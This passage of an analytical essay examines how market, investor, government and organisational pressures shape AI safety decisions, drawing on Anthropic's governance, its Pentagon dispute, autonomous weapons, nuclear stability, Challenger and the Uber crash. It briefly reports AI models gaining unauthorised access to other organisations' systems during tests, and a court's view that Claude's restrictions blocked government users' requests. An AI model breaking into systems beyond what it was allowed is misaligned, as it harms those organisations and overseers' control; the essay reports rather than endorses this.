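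Employees whose pay includes shares gain or lose with the company's value. Suppose an engineer with $5 million in shares thinks a model needs another three months of tests. If the delay would take 10% off the share price, it would cost her $500,000. One engineer usually has a negligible effect on the share price, so this pressure matters more for senior people and for collective decisions. Pledging shares to charity doesn't entirely remove the pressure, because an employee may want a high price for the sake of a cause she believes in.

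Staff can also resign, which is a serious threat in an industry that competes fiercely for skilled people. This threat can push decision-makers towards caution or away from it.

### Duties beyond profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The board could therefore hold back a profitable model without breaching its duties. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that the board could even dismiss the chief executive while openly expecting this to destroy a great deal of shareholder value, and still win in court, provided it had considered shareholders' interests through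 a reasonable process.

Public benefit status allows a company to be careful, but the law gives a hurried board the same latitude. Delaware protects a board's decision about how to balance competing interests if the decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, even if the company's conduct affects other people. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, that is about 24,000 shares. No court is known to have used this provision to make an AI developer slow down.

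Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. It has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it is not publicly known to have removed one over safety. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety, and points out that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

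This arrangement protects the founders from impatient shareholders but gives the public less protection from the founders. How Anthropic responds to financial pressure therefore depends a good deal on what the seven founders want. In this case, at least, the character of the decision-makers could make a large difference, though they own shares too. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow its frontier work alone but wants the whole industry to slow down.

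The best-known test of a board with duties beyond profit took place at OpenAI in November 2023. Its nonprofit board, which had no duty to maximise investors' returns, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but almost all of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left.

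A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and employees may have been loyal to him for reasons other than their shares. The episode therefore should not be treated as a contest between safety and money. It did show that any such board has limited power, because it can dismiss an executive but can't stop staff and investors from leaving.

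OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. In 2025 it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On paper this duty is stricter than Anthropic's, because it excludes profit from these decisions, whereas Anthropic's directors weigh it. A safety committee of the nonprofit can also halt a release, but it would still face pressure from the same employees and investors if it did so against management's wishes.

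### Reliability and the cost of failure

Some customers give a developer a commercial reason to be careful. Anthropic appeals to businesses by stressing safety. A business can demand guarantees in its contract, insist on its own tests, or cancel if a model proves unreliable. Events in the third quarter suggest that customers do leave, but Mowshowitz's account of that quarter is mostly about how good the models were at their work. Customers' demands probably do less for safeguards that protect people other than the customers.

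A public failure could be far more expensive, because victims can sue, regulators can intervene, and customers may stay away. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Investors nevertheless paid more than the expected price range for its shares. This suggests that a developer can survive a limited accident without much financial harm. It doesn't show that a serious one would be cheap, since investors may have judged these incidents minor or thought the company's prospects outweighed them.

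A serious accident would also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic warns that an incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation of the whole industry. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful.

Insurance could put a price on the danger in advance, since an insurer can charge a reckless developer more or refuse to cover it. This may not work for the worst cases. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so it need not count the victims' losses. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) calls for AI companies to publish a second prospectus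 on the risks to everybody else.

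## How governments and armed forces apply and feel pressure

A government can put more pressure on an AI developer than a private customer can, because it also makes the law and can forbid other companies from dealing with the developer. Government officials are under pressure too, mainly from the fear that another country will get ahead.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the US military's classified networks. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls it), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order is part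 of the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under such a contract, only the law limits what the military may do with a model.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them.

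Amodei also said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the department would be calling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

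Losing the contract was the least of these threats, since it was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. The label could have cost the company far more. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* explains that the department wanted to stop all military suppliers from contracting with Anthropic. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply both the military and Anthropic, so a strictly enforced ban could have cut off Anthropic's computing power.

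Hegseth applied the label on 3 March under two laws. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* identifies them as Section 3252, which covers defence purchasing, and Section 4713, which covers technology supply chains across government. Anthropic had to challenge the label under each law in a different court, and the results so far conflict.

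| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| **First ruling** | March: judge suspends the label | April: judges refuse to suspend the label |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, and that this did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

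In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority thought the risk was real. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulation. Whether or not the label was justified, a commander has reason to avoid software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation.

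Neither court requires the Pentagon to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order lets the military reject Anthropic's terms but not punish the company in its other business. The open question is therefore how much financial harm a government may do to a company beyond ceasing to be its customer. In April the D.C. Circuit judges described this further harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in MeriTalk).

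Other developers have to consider the same risk. Suppose a company wants to put a limit into a $200 million contract. If the worst outcome is losing the contract, the limit costs at most $200 million. If there is also a 20% chance that the government will drive away $5 billion of other business, the expected cost could reach $1.2 billion. Vincent (2026) reported on the news site DefenseScoop that in October, 17 former officials from both parties warned the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

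Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, while the request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the exclusion under Section 4713 stands.

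### What the refusal achieved

The Pentagon soon found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). According to a New York Times story in the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said that the first seven had accepted "any lawful use". Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

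Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of the two disputed uses, but the military could still get a model without Anthropic's limits. A buyer needs only one willing seller, so the least reluctant developer decides the outcome, as with the unilateralist's curse. The refusal may also have weakened the next developer's bargaining position. The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier gave that supplier some bargaining power, but Michael has since called that dependence a mistake and made sure to have several suppliers.

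The refusal may still have affected the terms that others obtained. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's own red lines, which include both of Anthropic's. Three days later, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers, which was close to Amodei's main worry. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reports that Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have sought the extra clause without the public row.

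As written, OpenAI's contract limits weapons use less strictly than a flat prohibition would. It bars the military from letting the model direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control, but the department writes that policy. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to the standards in force when it was signed, that its models run only in data centres and never on weapons, and that it keeps control of its safety filters. These arrangements could work well, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of them, and a model in a data centre could in principle pick targets for a drone with a good radio link.

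OpenAI opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. Some employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but both companies still took the work.

The dispute has not ruined Anthropic either, and its revenue kept growing. But the California court suspended the broadest measures within weeks, so we can't tell from that growth how much a full ban would have cost the company. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in.

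### Government pressure for caution

The same administration has also asked developers to slow down, at least briefly. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to design a way to examine the most capable models before release. The White House presented the result to the leading companies on 4 August, after several incidents in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a developer may volunteer a model for up to 30 days of review, while SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says at least 30 days. The government has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell which is right.

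A review that every leading developer accepts puts none of them behind the others, unlike a pause by only one of them. The country need not lose much of its lead either. If American developers are six months ahead of foreign ones and the government reviews every model for a month, the lead in released models falls to five months, but it does not keep falling, because developers can work on the next model during the review. The lead could shrink further if staff lose access to the model during the review, as Nolan says the framework may require, because AI companies increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. But restricting access would also reduce the danger from models inside the companies, which caused some of the summer's incidents.

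According to Nolan's sources, officials want to review models that are nearly ready to launch. By then a developer has spent most of the money and may have promised customers a date, so it has the most to lose by acting on a bad result. The framework also appears to leave out models that anyone can download, including those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Developers under review would have to wait while these competitors released their models.

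Nolan reports two opposing criticisms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a secret rulebook cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the arrangement as a disguised licensing system. A company that sells to the government and has watched the Anthropic dispute may indeed not feel free to refuse, even if the arrangement is called voluntary.

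By contrast, Hegseth's strategy requires suppliers to make new models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. One part of the government could therefore ask a developer to hold a model for 30 days while another waits to deploy it within the following 30.

### The fear of losing to China

American officials and executives often cite China when they argue for lighter regulation or faster adoption of AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have collected several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to accelerate American innovation and slow "geopolitical rivals". In September Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

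In 2017 China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in August 2025 it called for AI agents and devices to be in use across most of the economy by 2027. But some recent official statements stress safety. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

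Public statements are weak evidence of what a government will do, because a country racing in secret would also gain from making its rival feel safe, and a country that wanted to slow down might still boast. The Chinese statements still count against the assumption that only one side sees a danger.

The argument that competition with China justifies lighter AI rules depends on three claims, each of which could be wrong. First, regulation must slow American developers enough to matter, which a month's review may not do. Second, Chinese developers must be free of similar burdens. Since 2023, however, China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although political content is a large part of what officials check. Third, the harm from coming second must exceed the added danger from hurrying. Someone who accepts all three claims may still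 prefer some caution, because a country that is ahead can use part of its lead for testing.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: the United States might lose, the race might lead to a war, and the winner might lose control of what it built. The first is easy to overlook. Advocates of racing usually describe how bad a Chinese victory would be, but racing raises the stakes without guaranteeing that America wins.

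Nobody can reliably measure the lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Each side can therefore sincerely believe it is behind. Fear of blame probably also pushes officials toward speed, because a minister who argues for caution will have to answer for it if China pulls ahead, while hardly anyone will find out if a minister argues for speed and China was never close.

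### Speed as a duty

Hegseth's strategy turns this fear into instructions for people well below ministerial level. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend. He gave no estimate of either risk. The comparison surely depends on the use, since misidentifying a target can kill people but a clumsy summary of a supply report does little harm.

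The Department of War also ordered its AI office to measure how fast its leading projects deploy AI and report the results monthly. A new board may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers such as test and evaluation as operational risks.

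A project leader in this system who adds a month of tests has a worse figure to report that month. A fault that the tests might have prevented will appear in a monthly report only if it happens. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* claims that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. This slightly overstates the case, since Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps with missions, though speed is much easier to measure.

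Slow adoption also has drawbacks. One official told Vincent in September that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Another had banned staff from bringing him any work they had not run through AI at least once. He wanted to force them to learn, which is reasonable, but such an order also gives people a reason to use AI where it doesn't help.

### Weapons at machine speed

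Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said in a passage quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe that the United States would go down the path of autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Policymakers like Work know that such weapons can fail dangerously and would rather not have them. They may adopt them anyway because humans decide too slowly to keep up with an enemy that uses them.

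A missile attack can leave a ship's crew only seconds to decide whether to fire. Suppose the missile travels one kilometre a second and the ship detects it 20 kilometres away, 20 seconds before impact. If the ship's defences need eight seconds to track the missile and shoot it down, an officer has 12 seconds to decide. If the missile flies twice as fast, the officer has two seconds, which is too little time to think before pressing the button. For this reason navies have long used guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Automating the decision is harder when the targets include people, because the system may have to tell a soldier from a civilian, or recognise that someone is surrendering.

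Work's reasoning is defensive and depends on what the other side does. If both sides kept humans in control, neither would lose by it, so in principle they could reassure each other, as in a stag hunt. But compliance is hard to check, because a drone that waits for a human order can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Work's condition was that adversaries turn out to have adopted weapons that act without human orders, but a government may act on the suspicion that they have.

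Even Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons for good. He refused because he thought they were not ready, and he offered to help make them more reliable. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Competitive pressure affects judgements about readiness, since a general who fears that the enemy's system already works will accept a lower standard for his own.

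On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. As The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

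The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That is about a year before the UN experts' deadline. A drone command does not necessarily take humans out of decisions to kill, but it will have budgets, staff and plans by the time governments consider the experts' text, and governments find it harder to agree on rules that threaten existing programmes.

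### Why a defensive state might strike first

AI could also push a government towards starting a war it does not want. Suppose a state gains nothing from war and wants to be left alone. Its enemy has ten missile launchers, each able to do 10 units of damage, so the state would suffer 100 units if the enemy struck first. If the state strikes first, it can destroy only the launchers it can find. At present it can find four, so the enemy would fire back with the other six and do 60 units of damage.

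If the state thinks an attack is coming with probability p, it expects to lose 100 × p by waiting and 60 by striking first. It therefore does better to strike first if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If AI helps it find eight launchers instead of four, it loses only 20 by striking first, and the threshold falls to 20%.

The state is now much easier to frighten into war, even though it is no more aggressive than before and its AI works perfectly. Suppose it normally puts the chance of attack at 5%, and during a crisis an ambiguous radar signal raises this to 30%. Under the new threshold the state strikes, whereas under the old one it would have waited for better information. Its enemy can work this out, and so has reason to expect an attack as soon as it sees that the state is alarmed. If the enemy can also find most of the state's launchers, its own threshold for striking is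 low, and each side's fear of attack increases the other's.

The first few warheads to get through would destroy the largest cities, so each additional warhead would do less damage. Two surviving launchers might do 70 units of damage and six might do 90. Finding four more launchers would then lower the threshold from 90% to 70%, rather than from 60% to 20% as in the simpler calculation above. A state would have to find nearly all the launchers before a first strike looked much better than waiting, so the danger depends on whether AI could make that possible.

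### Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear powers hide weapons so that some would survive any attack. They put missiles on submarines, which are hard to detect, and on trucks, which can keep moving. Some analysts worry that AI could find these submarines and trucks by combing through far more data from satellites and underwater sensors than people can. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought in 2019 that it remained to be seen how plausible this was, and Rendall and colleagues describe analysts as still divided in 2026. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any advantage soon.

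Physics partly supports Fearon. Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so submarine hunters depend mainly on sound and other faint traces. AI can pick a weak signal out of noise better than older methods, but it cannot recover a signal that no sensor received. The side being hunted can also use AI, for example to plan quieter routes or make decoys more convincing.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once. Suppose a country has four at sea and the attacker has an 80% chance of locating each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds all four only 41% of the time. Even if each chance is 95%, at least one submarine escapes nearly a fifth of the time, and a single American Ohio-class submarine carries up to 20 missiles with several warheads each. However, the chances may not be independent. If AI revealed a trace that every submarine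 of one type leaves behind, the attacker could find them all at once. In either case, countries with few submarines have less protection. Britain, for instance, normally has one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol.

Trucks are easier to see from space but hard to hit. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time an intercontinental missile arrives half an hour later, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If the weapon takes only ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. AI could help an attacker follow the truck throughout and steer the weapon in flight, which would remove this problem. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed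 any. Both sensors and decoys have improved enormously since then.

On this evidence, AI does not yet threaten a large and varied nuclear force and may never do so, though smaller forces are less safe. But the pressure on leaders depends on what they believe, and they cannot test a claim about hidden submarines without fighting a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire. A government that doubts its missiles would survive may decide to launch them on the first warning of an attack, which leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm.

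A government under pressure may also be tempted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", that could pass on the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the leadership. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and other governments have given similar assurances. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honor such a commitment, and they think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

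## How pressure reaches decisions inside an organisation

A company's rivals, investors and government customers seldom deal with the engineer who decides how long to run a test. Pressure from them reaches her as a launch date, a budget or a shortage of staff, and she does what she can within those limits. A company can therefore become less careful without anyone ordering a shortcut.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

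The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen spent decades studying safety in industrial plants. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), he describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation fails if costs run too high, the staff cannot cope if the workload grows too heavy, and there is an accident if the work becomes too careless.

Managers avoid economic failure by asking for more efficiency, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both habits move the work towards the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns counteract this, but Rasmussen thought they worked only while someone kept them up, whereas the wish to save money and effort is constant.

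Pressure reduces safety testing in small steps. Suppose a team's safety tests take 100 hours, and an engineer drops a ten-hour part that has never found a fault. Nothing goes wrong, so the shorter version becomes normal, and the next engineer looks for savings in that. After seven cuts, each removing a tenth of the remaining time, the tests take about 48 hours.

Written rules do little to keep pressure from affecting decisions. Rasmussen observed that staff practically never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them could not foresee every local condition. Civil servants can even go on strike by following the rules exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, and reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70% to 80% of cases. Rasmussen considered this misleading, because something else would very likely have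 set off the accident later if that person had acted differently. His argument applies the strong version of the claim that pressure causes risk to the person whose action set off the accident.

His evidence came from investigations of disasters, including the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. He attributed them to a gradual drift under competitive pressure to cut costs. But organisations that cut costs for years without an accident are rarely investigated, so these cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. Chernobyl also fits his explanation poorly, because the plant belonged to the Soviet state and had no commercial competitors. Any pressure on its operators must have come from elsewhere.

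### Why competent people miss the boundary

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in different departments and companies. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company took on too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. The ferry company's managers had also put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently. The people making each decision could hardly see how it would combine with the others.

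Hazardous industries usually have several safeguards against the same accident, an approach called defence in depth. It prevents a single failure from causing a disaster, but it also means that nothing visible happens when somebody weakens one safeguard.

Suppose one in 20 of a company's software releases has a serious fault, and three departments each run an independent check that catches 90% of such faults. A fault then reaches customers in one release out of 20,000. If two departments drop their checks, this rises to one in 200, a hundred times the original risk. Even so, a company with ten releases a year would have a 78% chance of seeing no failure in five years.

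If all three departments drop their checks, each believing that the other two are still running theirs, each expects a risk of one in 2,000 when the actual risk is one in 20. No department has misjudged its own check, so more skill within each department would not reveal the mistake. To find it, someone would have to look at all three checks together.

A wider safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt to it and use it up. Rasmussen preferred to show staff where the boundary of safe operation lies and let them practise working near it.

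### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. At ignition, the pressure inside a booster opened the joints slightly, and the O-rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, which rubber does more slowly when it is cold.

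Engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion, but their analysis suggested that the ring still had a margin of safety, so NASA kept flying while they tried to fix the problem. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, because the shuttle kept coming back, the repeated fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

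The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which an organisation departs from its own standard, sees no harm from it, and treats the departure as the new standard. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, began as a search for a case in which an organisation had broken its rules. But she found in the archives that NASA had followed a clear procedure for its decisions. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports that she spent years reading flight reviews and engineering drawings, and came to call the managers' rule violations "alleged".

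Schedule pressure is only part of Vaughan's explanation. According to a summary in PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), she also blamed knowledge being scattered among groups that kept it to themselves, and a culture in which people explained away unwanted test results. The scattered knowledge resembles the case of the three departments that each drop a check without knowing that the others have done the same.

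NASA's shuttle had completed 24 missions without losing a crew, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, there would still have been an 8% chance that all 24 would return safely.

### The burden of proof before the launch

Allan McDonald was the senior representative at the launch site for Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer. The day before the launch, he heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (-8°C) by morning, and he was "really worried" about the seals, he later told Retro Report, a documentary producer. Thiokol and NASA arranged an emergency teleconference for that evening.

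Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the advice. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch, which went ahead at 36°F (2°C).

The engineers' evidence was hard to interpret. The coldest launch had damaged the seals, but so had one at 75°F. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the participants had compared only the flights with damage. If they had included every flight, they would have seen damage after all the launches below 61°F and after only four of the 21 warmer ones. Better analysis of the data they had would have strengthened the case for waiting, so skill could still have made a difference that night.

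Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In an ordinary flight review, the contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly.

This reversal matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that the seals will fail, and they accept a claim only if they are at least 90% sure of it. If engineers must show that the launch is safe, the managers cancel it, because they are only 70% sure that it is. With the same beliefs and the same standard of proof, they go ahead if engineers must show that it is unsafe, because they are only 30% sure of that.

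When a launch date is fixed and everybody expects a launch, the person who wants to wait often has to give reasons instead of the person who wants to launch, even if nobody decided it should work that way.

### Disagreement with Vaughan's account

Before Vaughan, many social scientists explained the launch by groupthink, the tendency of close groups to suppress doubts and dismiss outsiders. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* explains that they applied this idea to the worried engineers, who worked for an outside firm, and to NASA's record of never having lost a crew in flight. The commission and the press had favoured a simpler story, in which managers under pressure knowingly overrode a warning. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* says Vaughan mainly aimed to refute that story of "amoral calculation".

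Some critics think she judged the managers too leniently. They argue that if the crew's safety had come first, the managers would have listened to the two engineers who knew most about the joints. They also see NASA's choice of a shuttle without a crew escape system as proof that it had other priorities.

The normalisation of deviance explains well why NASA was still flying with a faulty joint in 1986. It is less convincing as an explanation of the teleconference, where experts gave a specific warning and the managers had to do more than continue a habit. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, notes that McDonald kept supporting a delay and later brought the teleconference to the commission's attention.

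In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven after a piece of foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it. The investigation board's findings were similar to those on Challenger. NASA's leadership had changed a good deal in the 17 years between the accidents, which suggests that replacing individuals had not been enough to prevent a second one. The similarity does not show how much of the problem came from schedule pressure and how much from a culture that new managers had inherited.

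### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

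| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did |
|---|---|
| **5.6** | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| **5.2 to 2.7** | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| **2.6** | Classified her as a bicycle |
| **1.5** | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| **1.2** | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second hold on braking |
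| **0.2** | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the test operators routinely met such people and trained for them.

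Uber had restricted two separate braking functions. Its own software delayed hard braking by one second in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, even if braking would have made the impact less severe.

The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below ten miles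 an hour in the other three.

With both functions restricted, Uber depended on the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without consequence. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. It then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more test cars, and gave the driver a tablet for recording events. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

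Uber had a reason for each of these decisions, but together they left a single distracted person as the main protection against a crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their inattention, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite lacking experience in safety management. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few they checked in the ten months before the crash showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

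### Market and career pressure at Uber

In February 2019, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that Uber's engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared competitors. They said the car had detected the woman early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. They also said the engineers felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

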